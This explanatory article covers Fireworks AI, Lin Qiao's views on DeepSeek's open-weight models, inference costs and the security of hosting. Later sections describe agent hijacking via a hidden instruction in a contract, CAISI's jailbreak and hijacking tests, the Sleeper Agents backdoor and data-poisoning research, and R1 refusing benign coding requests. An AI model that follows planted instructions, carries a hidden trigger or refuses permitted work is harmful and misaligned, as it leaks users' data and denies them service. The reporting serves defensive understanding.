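# Lin Qiao on DeepSeek and serving Chinese open-weight models in the United States

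## Lin Qiao, Fireworks and the arrival of DeepSeek

Lin Qiao is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. Some of the best-known models it runs are Chinese. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its models V3 and R1 in the winter of 2024–25, Fireworks put both on its own servers within days and sold access to them. Qiao has since discussed in interviews why Chinese laboratories with fewer powerful chips have done so well, and what happens to a company's data when the company uses a foreign model on American servers.

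Qiao studied at Fudan University in Shanghai and earned a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara. She worked on a database engine at IBM and on data platforms at LinkedIn before joining Meta in 2015, according to AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Lin Qiao*. At Meta she led work on PyTorch, the open-source software that much of the industry uses to build and train models. Bordeaux (2026) writes in *Fireworks AI* that Qiao's team there grew from five engineers to more than 300. She left in 2022 to start Fireworks with six co-founders, most of them also from Meta.

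### Weights, inference and what Fireworks sells

A language model is in practice a long list of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training. The weights are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. Using them to produce an answer is called inference. The computer splits the prompt into tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and uses the weights to calculate a likely next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Each token takes computing time, so providers usually charge by the million tokens. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed for each token.

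OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models are closed, meaning that the companies sell access to them but keep the weights private. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that it published the weights and anyone may download and run them, though it did not publish everything else. Its V3 paper gives the amount of training text, 14.8 trillion tokens, but includes little about where the text came from, as Willison (2024) noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* the day the paper appeared.

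Fireworks is an inference provider for open-weight models. Bordeaux describes two main ways to buy its service. In a serverless deployment, customers share Fireworks' GPUs, the chips that do the calculation, and pay for what they use. In a dedicated deployment, Fireworks reserves GPUs for one customer. This costs more when the GPUs are idle but gives steadier speed and stronger separation from other customers. Fireworks also sells tools for adapting an open model to a customer's data.

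Fireworks earns money when businesses choose open models, and much of that spending would otherwise go to the sellers of closed ones, so Qiao's arguments for open models also promote her own product. "Our business model is mainly focused on open models", she told Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post in 2025. She added that Fireworks gives customers private tests for comparing models and shows them the result when a closed model does better.

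That product has grown fast. In July 2026 Fireworks raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $17.5 billion and announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion. Annualised revenue had been $280 million the previous October, according to *Candid with Index* (2026), published by Index Ventures, which co-led the round. Index put daily traffic at more than 43 trillion tokens. The company had about 200 staff and expected to double its annualised revenue by the end of the year, according to 20VC's *Lin Qiao* (2026), the notes to a podcast interview. These figures come from Fireworks and its investors, and they do not always match. Bordeaux reports that 95% of the tokens came from models specialised on customers' data, while Index puts the share at about two-thirds. By October Fireworks was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $30–40 billion, according to a Business Insider report relayed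 by 智东西's *黄仁勋投的复旦女学霸，又要融资了！估值冲刺2688亿* (2026).

### Three routes for one prompt

Suppose a lawyer pastes a confidential contract into an AI tool and asks for a summary. Encryption can protect the contract as it crosses the internet, but in ordinary services the machine running the model has to work on the readable text. Who could see the contract therefore depends on who operates that machine, and knowing who trained the model isn't enough to tell.

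The first route is DeepSeek's own app or its API, which lets other software send requests to its models. The customer contracts with DeepSeek, which handles both the prompt and the answer. Many Americans took this route early. Stoyanovich (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, told a House subcommittee that the app came out on 10 January 2025 and soon topped Apple's US App Store. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the American chipmaker Cerebras, warned that using the app meant "sending your data to China", in an interview with Meyer (2025), in *AI chipmaker Cerebras says it’s been ‘crushed with demand’ for China’s DeepSeek*. Feldman was selling an alternative at the time. On this route DeepSeek also decides which model answers. In late 2025 it reassigned two existing model names in its API to a newer model, V3.2, so software still using those names got a different model, as Fireworks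 AI pointed out to its customers.

On the second route, the lawyer's software sends the contract to an American inference provider, which runs its own copy of the weights. Fireworks AI tells customers that it hosts DeepSeek's models on servers in North America and the EU, that it does not pass requests on to DeepSeek's API, and that DeepSeek has no access to prompts or answers. The contract still leaves the law firm, because Fireworks' machines must process it, and the firm relies on Fireworks' promise not to store it. Many of Fireworks' customers make software for others, so the text may also go through another company before it reaches Fireworks.

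Intruders are a risk on this route too, because a provider serves many customers at once. On 9 October 2026 Fireworks disclosed that someone had broken in with internal credentials. It first said that a small number of customers' API keys might have leaked and that models and data were untouched. DoNews' *FireworksAI* reports that a later update confirmed the theft of both keys and customer data. The data it lists includes billing information, fragments of datasets and the weights of unfinished models, but not prompts.

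The third route keeps the contract inside the firm, which downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, so neither DeepSeek nor a provider receives anything. But at one byte per weight, the full R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes, far more than a single GPU holds in memory, and the firm needs people to keep the system running. DeepSeek also released smaller models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, that it had trained on R1's outputs, a method called distillation. The smallest runs on a good consumer graphics card, but these models are generally weaker than the full R1. A firm can also install the weights on machines it rents from a cloud company and manage them itself, which gives it control of the software but not of the building or the hardware.

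The weights can be the same on all three routes. Fireworks tells customers that it serves DeepSeek's models unaltered, at full precision, with no filtering of its own and no hidden instructions. Switching hosts therefore changes who receives the contract but does not remove anything DeepSeek trained into the model.

### V3, R1 and the rush to American servers

DeepSeek put the weights of V3 online on 25 December 2024 without explanation and published the paper the next day. Fireworks AI's catalogue entry for the model, *DeepSeek V3*, has a creation date of 30 December, though customers may have first been able to use it on a different day. AIM Research's *Startups Aren’t About Incremental Changes Says Lin Qiao* reported the early price as $0.90 per million tokens. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V3*, a page of test results, lists the same rate for both input and output. At that price, a summary of the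 lawyer's contract (10,000 tokens in and 500 out) would have cost just under one cent.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including for profit. An American company could therefore sell access to R1 without negotiating with DeepSeek. Fireworks AI's catalogue entry for *DeepSeek R1 (Fast)* has the same date as the release, and Fireworks was certainly offering the model within the week.

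R1's early price on Fireworks was $8 per million input or output tokens, much higher than V3's, according to Fireworks AI's blog post *DeepSeek R1*, which includes a screenshot from 24 January. Customers also pay for the reasoning tokens. If R1 had written 3,000 tokens of reasoning before its 500-token summary, the lawyer's bill would have been about eleven cents. R1 has as many weights as V3, so size cannot explain the difference in price. Fireworks wrote in the same post that it was still optimising R1 and expected to make it faster and cheaper. Fireworks' catalogue now offers both models only on dedicated GPUs.

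The post also described Fireworks as one of very few platforms hosting DeepSeek's models, but by 30 January Cerebras, the chipmaker Groq and the search company Perplexity had also begun to offer versions of R1, Meyer reported. "We were crushed with demand," Feldman said of the ten days since the release. Cerebras was serving the 70-billion-weight model, one of the smaller ones, and pitched business customers on the second route, using the same technology on American servers. Amazon later reported that thousands of customers had deployed R1 since late January through Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

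Investors had the opposite reaction. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Much of the excitement was about how cheaply DeepSeek claimed to have trained its models.

It is harder to tell how much of the demand reached Fireworks. According to Bordeaux, the company processed 140 billion tokens a day in July 2024 and more than 10 trillion a day in November 2025, but neither figure separates DeepSeek's models from the others. The evidence from Cerebras and Amazon is also weaker than it sounds. Both companies were describing their own sales, Feldman gave no number, and a deployment can be anything from a brief test to a finished product. Still, the evidence shows that many businesses wanted to try R1 without sending their data to DeepSeek.

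### What Qiao has said, and when

No quotation from Qiao about DeepSeek has turned up from January or February 2025, when interest was at its height. AIM Research quoted her at length while V3 was new on Fireworks, but on her career, her company and AI in general. The later record is uneven, because several of the interviews exist only as audio or video, with no public transcript to be found. In rough order of date, the main ones are these:

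- 5 Year Frontier's *DeepSeek Deployed, How Open Source Wins, The Small Model Revolution* is a podcast episode, probably from early 2025. It carries no date, but its description gives Fireworks' total funding as $77 million, which puts it before the company's $250 million round of October 2025. No transcript has surfaced, and the title is no evidence of what Qiao thinks.
- The earliest interview after R1 with a firm date is The MAD Podcast's *Why This Ex-Meta Leader is Rethinking AI Infrastructure* (2025), from 27 March. Its description is about PyTorch and Fireworks' platform. TWIML AI's *Closing the Loop Between AI Training and Inference with Lin Qiao* (2025) followed on 12 August.
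- The Turing Post interview, also from 2025, has a written transcript. Se asked why Chinese laboratories had been so successful, naming DeepSeek's R1 and two other Chinese models, and Qiao gave a full answer. Se used GPT-5 to edit the text, so the wording may not be exactly what Qiao said.
- Some time after the October 2025 funding round, Qiao spoke to John Furrier of theCUBE, a technology video channel. Furrier brought up DeepSeek and distillation. Qiao agreed that working so closely with a model is hard and moved on to Fireworks' plans for customers.
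- SuperDataScience's *90% of The World’s Data is Private*, from March 2026, has a full if error-ridden transcript. It contains her clearest published remarks on cost and on where data goes.
- On 20 July 2026 the podcast 20VC released a long interview. The chapter list, posted by 20VC (2026), has a passage of about three minutes headed "Should We Trust Chinese AI Models?" Her answer is not available in writing.

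In the available written records of her comments on these subjects, Qiao tends to discuss Chinese models, or open models, as a group. Her answer to Se and her remarks to SuperDataScience about data and hosting do not mention DeepSeek by name. Applying these comments to V3 or R1 is reasonable, since both are open-weight models that Fireworks hosts, but it is still an inference.

Two other kinds of text are easy to mistake for Qiao's views. One is a show's summary of its own episode. For instance, an undated description from This Week in AI says open models match closed ones on everyday tasks and are about six months behind on complex work, but Qiao was one of two guests and the sentence is not a quotation. The other is Fireworks' marketing, which is more favourable to DeepSeek than anything in her transcripts. It says the laboratory has done more than any other organisation to show that efficiency,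 and not only scale, can produce leading models.

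## What Qiao says DeepSeek showed about cost and open models

Before V3 existed, Qiao expected open models to catch up with closed ones, and the Chinese laboratories' later results supported her view. The page for Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Fireworks Founder Lin Qiao on How Fast Inference and Small Models* advertises her prediction of when the two would converge. PodRocket's 2024 listing dates the episode to 13 August 2024, four months before DeepSeek published V3.

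### Why open and closed models might converge

Qiao made her fullest argument in 2025, in the machine-edited interview with Se. She said Chinese laboratories often have "fewer powerful GPUs" but still get remarkable results. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, according to Caixin Global (2025). The H800 is a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules.

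Qiao took these results as a sign that closed and open models are becoming similar in quality. In her account, quality depends on training techniques and data, and both are becoming more alike across laboratories. Researchers spread techniques when they change jobs and publish their work, which leaves less "secret sauce" than before. Laboratories also draw on similar public datasets and hire the same labelling companies.

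Computing power is missing from that account, even though Qiao had just mentioned the shortage of chips. It returns in her next step. Once everyone has the same public data, she said, the race is to generate more and better data, with large models writing synthetic examples to train smaller ones. She called this capital-intensive. A laboratory with more chips can produce and filter more of these examples, so her own argument gives the richest laboratories a way to stay ahead. (American companies have accused Chinese ones of taking such examples from their models without permission.)

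The argument is also more consistent with a steady lag than with equality, because techniques take time to spread through papers and job moves. Caixin Global attributed DeepSeek's success partly to a "fast follower" strategy. A follower avoids the cost of the leader's failed experiments but has to wait for the leader's results. The claim about data is harder to judge, at least for DeepSeek, which disclosed little about the text it used for V3.

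Qiao limited the claim to text. She told Se that closed models were ahead in voice, images and video because their makers had invested heavily there, and that open models would take longer to catch up. They have begun to catch up. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has built-in visual understanding, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026).

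In March 2026 Qiao told SuperDataScience that convergence would "become more prominent" that year. She also said in that interview that laboratories' research was starting to diverge, with some stronger at chat and others at coding, images or long documents. Both can be true, since two models with the same average score may differ greatly on one job, and those differences may matter more to a customer than the average.

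### Designing a model to be cheap to run

Qiao also told Se that laboratories were now training "with inference in mind", meaning they adjust a model's design so that it runs faster and more cheaply without losing accuracy. She named no design, but V3's mixture of experts is a good example.

In a conventional, or dense, model, every token passes through all the weights. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one that handles every token. A router selects eight of the 256 for each token, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. The amount of calculation grows roughly with the number of weights in use, so V3 needs about one-eighteenth as much as a dense model of the same size. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model could match V3 with fewer than 671 billion weights.

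The design reduces computation but not memory use, because any expert might be needed for the next token and all 671 billion weights have to stay loaded. A firm running V3 for a few employees would pay for a rack of GPUs that sat mostly idle. A host with thousands of simultaneous requests can keep the experts busy and divide the cost among its customers. Qiao described Fireworks to SuperDataScience as an "aggregator" of demand. She was talking about customers who cannot predict their traffic, but the memory needed for models like V3 is another reason for customers to share machines.

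DeepSeek has since taken the design further. V4 Pro, from 2026, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights per token, according to *FW DeepSeek V4 Pro*, Microsoft's catalogue entry for the version that Fireworks hosts. It has more than twice as many weights as V3 but uses only a third more per token. DeepSeek also changed the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it. The new version needs less memory and calculation for long texts, according to Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. Qiao had told Se to expect "small but important architectural tweaks" of this kind rather than massive leaps.

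### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek became famous for the cost of training V3, about $5.6 million. Qiao does not mention this figure in any of her interviews that have a full transcript. Much of the commentary in January 2025 treated the figure as the cost of creating a leading model, and some confused it with the cost of running one.

In its V3 paper, DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. On 2,048 chips, the work would take about 57 days.

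The number of hours is believable. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. With 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the hours DeepSeek gave for pre-training, each chip had to average around 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which well-run training often reaches.

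But the $5.6 million covers only one successful run. The paper itself excludes earlier research and trial experiments on design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the price of buying a cluster, and R1's extra training in reasoning, which came later. Comparing it with an American laboratory's annual budget means comparing the last step of a project with a whole research programme. V3 is good evidence that a final training run can be cheap, but it does not show that a newcomer with $5.6 million could have made V3.

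### Serving and adapting someone else's model

Fireworks' costs are different because it did not train the models it hosts. "We do not have pre-training costs", Qiao told SuperDataScience, whereas a frontier lab has to recover billions of dollars through its prices. Fireworks starts from the finished weights and pays for inference and post-training, which she called much cheaper. V3's own figures are consistent with her claim about post-training, which accounted for only about $10,000 of the total at $2 per GPU-hour.

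How much a host saves per token by not paying for pre-training depends on how many tokens the laboratory would have sold. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on pre-training and then serves 43 trillion tokens a day, the traffic that Index Ventures reports for Fireworks. Spread over a year of that traffic, pre-training costs about six cents per million tokens, or about sixty cents with a tenth of the traffic. Leading closed models cost tens of dollars per million output tokens, so Qiao's explanation can account for only a small part of the price difference unless pre-training costs far more or the traffic is far smaller. Closed laboratories also pay for staff, experiments and the next model, and no other company can undercut them with the same weights, whereas hosts of an open model compete directly with one another.

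The saving does not always lower the price customers pay. The Chinese company Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for its open-weight model Kimi K3, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm. Fireworks charges the same, though it paid nothing towards training K3.

The largest saving Qiao claims comes from adapting a model to one product. In a talk to start-ups, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models*, she showed results from Genspark, which makes research and presentation tools. She said its adapted model did slightly better than a frontier model at a "5 to 10 times cost reduction". When an audience member asked about return on investment, she gave the same range for post-training in general, which would let a company serve five to ten times the traffic on the same budget.

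The mechanism is plausible. A product that only makes slides does not need a model that can also prove theorems, so a developer can distill a smaller model and run that instead. The evidence is weaker, because Genspark is the only case for which Qiao gave the figure. She also cited the coding companies Cursor and Factory and the healthcare companies Doximity and Heidi, but for the quality of their models. All five are Fireworks customers. She did not name the model that Genspark started from, so the case is not evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

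The training itself doesn't have to cost much. For models with more than 300 billion weights, Fireworks AI charges $10 per million training tokens for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A run on 100 million tokens would cost $1,000. Skilled people need much longer to prepare good data and reliable tests, and Qiao warned that teams can "burn money and time" and still be disappointed.

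### A billion tokens a month

The table compares prices for a company whose software produces a billion output tokens a month. The newest DeepSeek model on Fireworks' price list is V4.1 Flash 1017, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The closed model is Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40. Anthropic cut those prices from $10 and $50 when it released the model on 9 November, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An open model may need more tokens for the same work, so the last column doubles the token count for the two open models.

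| Model | Price per million output tokens | One billion tokens | If it needs twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 on Fireworks | $1.20 | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Kimi K3 on Fireworks | $15 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $40,000 | – |

DeepSeek's model is 33 times cheaper per output token, and almost 17 times cheaper if it needs twice as many. The gap stays large when input tokens are included. With twenty input tokens for every output token, as in the lawyer's contract example, the bills would be $7,200 for DeepSeek's model and $200,000 for the other, before any discount for repeated text. Fireworks charges 50% more for some models when a customer wants only American servers. If that applied here, it would raise the $1,200 to $1,800.

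Renting dedicated GPUs could wipe out the saving. At one byte each, V4.1 Flash's 552 billion weights would fill most of the memory of four Nvidia B200 GPUs, which Fireworks rents out at $13 an hour each. Running all four for a 30-day month costs about $37,000, nearly as much as the Fable bill. A dedicated deployment makes sense for a company with far more traffic than this, or one willing to pay for the separation.

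Doubling the token count is a reasonable precaution. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran V4 Pro through its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, and the model produced 190 million output tokens, which the firm described as high. The run still cost $1,071, against $4,811 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek has since said that its October update to V4.1 Flash gives shorter outputs than the previous version (Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026).

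These comparisons favor open models in one respect, because the cheapest open models are not the best ones. In July, Artificial Analysis put the cost of an average task at $0.94 for Kimi K3, then the strongest open model, and $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.04. Customers who want the best open model may therefore save little, but those whose work is easy enough for a DeepSeek model can save a lot.

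### How far behind open models are

In late April 2026, the best open models scored 54 on the same index, six points below the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). V4 Pro, then a preview, was eight points below GPT-5.5. In July, Kimi K3 reached third place among all models. When DeepSeek released the finished V4 Pro in August, it was about ten points behind the best closed models. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its tests, so the April and August gaps are not strictly comparable, but they don't indicate that DeepSeek was catching up.

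DeepSeek's own results for V4.1-Flash look better. The company said in September that the model beat Kimi K3 on several tests of coding, cybersecurity and automation, and beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some. Moonshot and Anthropic now have newer models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2, so the summer's scores are only a rough guide to the gap in December.

How far open models appear to lag can also depend on the benchmark. In a conversation published by Interconnects AI, one speaker complained that people pick a favourite benchmark to show that a new open model is at the frontier, and others pick another to show that it is a year behind. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that coding and computer-use benchmarks do track reasonably well what people use models for.

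The six-month lag appears in This Week in AI's description, and no transcript confirms that it is Qiao's own estimate. The scores are consistent with a weaker version of her claim, that open models have come close enough to closed ones for many jobs but the best closed models still lead on the hardest.

### Who pays for the next model

Fireworks avoids the cost of pre-training only because others pay for it and give the weights away. Seven of the twelve models on its main price list come from Chinese laboratories. If those laboratories stopped publishing weights, Fireworks could keep serving the models it has, since DeepSeek cannot take back a copy released under the MIT licence. But those models would soon be outdated. Qiao told SuperDataScience that models depreciate very fast, with a new one at the top of the rankings every few weeks.

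Qiao does not answer this objection directly in the published transcripts. She comes closest in the interview with Se, who asked why Meta had become more cautious about open models. Qiao replied that Meta had not made a final decision and that Google and others in the United States were also releasing open models. She said each release helps a laboratory's reputation by showing its research and talent, and that competition keeps raising the standard. That explains why some companies publish weights, but reputation alone may not be enough reason to keep funding training runs that cost billions.

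Such decisions can change quickly. Meta later released its Muse model as a closed one. According to the same This Week in AI description, Qiao thought this made sense for consumer products but would disappoint the open-source community. Fireworks' price list now includes Muse Spark Open, along with models from Nvidia and OpenAI, so the company could still sell models without the Chinese laboratories, though its selection would be weaker.

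In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that sets three tiers of conditions for releasing its models' weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek may release a model that is less capable than the strongest existing open model. One that matches or exceeds the strongest open model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. DeepSeek will publish the weights of a model at the global frontier only with documented evidence that it stays safely below the company's red lines. It judges each area of risk separately, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It also tests the weights without the protections of its own service, because other people will run them that way. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but under this policy a model that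 matched the best closed ones at cyberattacks would be among the hardest for Fireworks to get.

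## What hosting outside China protects, and what it does not

Qiao made her clearest published statement on data security to SuperDataScience in March 2026. She said large companies had been more careful than start-ups about open models, partly because their legal teams wanted to understand the licences, but they had begun to see that "this model actually is not going to send data to other countries". A provider that hosts the model in the United States can secure its inputs and outputs. She added that companies had other concerns, such as whether a model stays within guardrails, the limits on what it may generate.

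Qiao's statements about the model are engineering claims, and they are nearly always right. She also made a promise about the host, which some of Fireworks' customers had reason to doubt eight months later. She devoted one sentence to guardrails, although most of the faults researchers have found in DeepSeek's models concern their output.

### Why a file of weights sends nothing

A model's weights are only numbers, and a host has to load them into inference software to get an answer. Only the software can open a network connection, and the host chooses the software. The weights cannot contact a server in China by themselves, no matter how DeepSeek trained them. A host can also run the model on machines without internet access.

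Hosts need to take some care with the files around the weights. Some older formats can contain code that runs when the file loads. DeepSeek publishes its weights in safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and their labels. But the download also includes short Python files, which a careful host reads or replaces. Someone could also tamper with the files at the download site. Hugging Face, a main source of open weights, found an intruder in part of its systems in July 2026 but no evidence of changes to public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

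A model can still cause a leak when someone connects it to tools. An agent is a model inside a program that carries out some of the model's output as commands, such as searching the web or sending email. Suppose the lawyer from the earlier example uses an agent with access to email, and the other side's contract contains a hidden instruction for any AI to forward the file to an outside address. The model may follow the instruction and write the command, and the program then sends the email. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. The contract leaves the firm even though the model runs on an American server, and DeepSeek need not be involved.

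The customer's own software makes that connection, so the customer can block it, for example by limiting the addresses an agent may contact or having a person approve each email. Qiao's statement is strongest for a model that only returns text and weaker for agents, which are a growing part of what Fireworks' customers build.

### What Fireworks promises

Fireworks AI's undated FAQ about V3 and R1 promises that DeepSeek doesn't receive prompts or answers, which follows from the hosting set-up. The FAQ's other promises, such as leaving the models unaltered and not storing prompts, depend on Fireworks' conduct. Customers can test whether the answers match those from another copy of the weights, but they can't see from outside whether a server keeps their prompts.

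Fireworks AI also states that it has zero data retention "by default", which allows exceptions for services that need to store data. Those services mattered in the break-ins of October 2026.

In a forum thread titled *Privacy policy of Deepseek*, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said that it ran V3 through Fireworks and did not use DeepSeek's API. It said its existing agreement with Fireworks met its privacy and security policies. Cursor also wrote that it ran the model "ourselves", which is true only in the sense that it chose and paid for the provider. A programmer's code went from Cursor to Fireworks, so DeepSeek's privacy policy did not apply to it, but the programmer had to rely on the security of two American companies.

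### Faults that come with the weights

Moving a model to an American server removes any filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. In early 2025, for instance, users of DeepSeek's app saw the model begin to answer questions on sensitive subjects before the app deleted the answers. But DeepSeek also trained the model to refuse or slant some answers, and that training is in the weights. Fireworks AI acknowledges this when it says it adds no moderation "beyond DeepSeek's built-in policies". Tests of downloaded weights therefore apply directly to the model on Fireworks, but tests of DeepSeek's app or API are weak evidence of how it behaves there.

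The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested downloaded weights on its own servers for its September 2025 *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. It compared R1, its May 2025 update and the later V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

In one test, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment that contained malicious instructions. Agents built on the updated R1, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In another test, CAISI made openly harmful requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's training. The updated R1 complied with 94% of them,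 compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

Some of the gap CAISI found may come from filters, which the makers of closed models can add because outsiders reach those models only through the makers' servers. Downloaded weights come with no such filters. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad. But a business choosing between a closed service and DeepSeek's weights on a host that adds no filters is making much the same comparison as CAISI did.

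The results vary by Chinese model and by language. When CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English. An American company that works only in English would encounter less censorship than one with Chinese-speaking customers.

In November 2025, CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether irrelevant details about a customer, such as a location or a religious group, affected the code that R1 and several Western models wrote. It gave each model 50 tasks, each worded in 121 ways and repeated five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. CrowdStrike used R1's open weights so that filters on DeepSeek's API could not affect the results.

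When prompts contained no politically sensitive details, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. When the code was for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused 45% of the time, while the Western models almost never refused. In many of its refusals, R1 had already planned the program in its reasoning.

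CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow Chinese rules on political content might have had side effects elsewhere. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had taught the model to sabotage particular groups. For most American businesses, the 19% baseline matters more than the increase, because few of their prompts mention Tibet. A flaw in nearly one program in five is a reason to check all of R1's code.

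### Backdoors

A backdoor is a deliberate version of this problem, in which the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reported finding one in DeepSeek's weights, but their tests weren't designed to search for hidden triggers.

Researchers have shown that backdoors are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that provoked bad behaviour, some models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

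Ordinary testing is poor at finding such triggers because there are so many candidates. V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so there are around 2 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers of just three tokens. Trying them all at a million a second would take nearly 70 years. A tester would instead start with likely triggers, such as company names or dates, and might find a crude backdoor that way.

Open weights do let a company check a model's internal calculations for signs of a backdoor, which a closed model's customers cannot do. Anthropic later found that a simple classifier could almost always detect from these calculations when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave. But the researchers warned that the method might work so well only because of how they had built those backdoors, and nobody knows whether it would catch one that a capable laboratory had tried to hide.

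A backdoor also does not need the developer's help. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion weights a simple backdoor that made them produce gibberish. American laboratories also train on text from the open web, so an outsider could try the same with their models. DeepSeek differs in that the Chinese government might put pressure on the developer itself, and testing the weights cannot show how likely that is.

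### Retraining, filters and American models

Censorship is the easiest of these faults to reduce, because testers know roughly which subjects to try. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Its experts identified about 300 such subjects, which it used to build a training set of 40,000 prompts. Perplexity reported that the new model answered these questions without losing ability in mathematics and reasoning.

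The repair was less complete than it seemed. Rager and colleagues, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), tested the 70-billion-weight version. It appeared uncensored at full precision, but when they compressed the weights to save memory, it again gave some of the official Chinese answers. Hosts often compress models to cut costs, so Fireworks' promise to serve DeepSeek's models at full precision has some practical value.

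Further training can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this could happen when a model was adapted to a new task, even if the training data was harmless. Qiao recommends continuous adaptation for every application, so a customer who follows her advice should repeat the safety tests after each round of training.

Filters check the text that goes into and comes out of a model. A second model can block harmful requests or check an agent's commands before they run, and standard scanning tools can find many of the flaws in generated code. Fireworks adds no filter to DeepSeek's models, so customers have more control but must build the guardrails that Qiao mentioned. Filters do little against a slanted summary because it contains nothing obviously harmful.

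American models have many of the same weaknesses. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models in 2025 and found security flaws in 45% of the code they wrote. The figure isn't comparable with CrowdStrike's 19%, because the tasks were different, but it suggests that companies should check generated code whatever its origin. American models sometimes failed CAISI's tests too, but the DeepSeek models it tested did so much worse on hijacking and jailbreaks that the American failures are a poor excuse for theirs. Those DeepSeek models date from 2025, and their scores don't show how V4 Pro or V4.1 Flash would do.

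### The break-ins of October 2026

None of these faults played any known part in the worst security failure Fireworks has disclosed. The break-in it disclosed on 9 October 2026, three days after discovering it, was the first of two. On 23 October attackers got into an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that access to reach the machines. Fireworks described both incidents in an updated notice on 9 November, as Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). The second exposed invoices and payment history as well as datasets. It involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

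Fireworks blamed the first break-in on a criminal group that steals access to AI models and resells it. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) cautions that the site could not check this claim. Google's security researchers had seen this kind of theft leave victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, Greig wrote. Fireworks did not say who was behind the second break-in.

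Fireworks also said that it had found no effect on its inference service and, according to DoNews, no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked. Notion, a Fireworks customer that makes software for documents and notes, did find transcripts of its users' AI chats in the stolen data, but it traced them to Insights, a feature for which Fireworks sorted chats into categories to help customers understand how they used AI. Notion said in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that the theft affected fewer than 1% of workspaces and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them.

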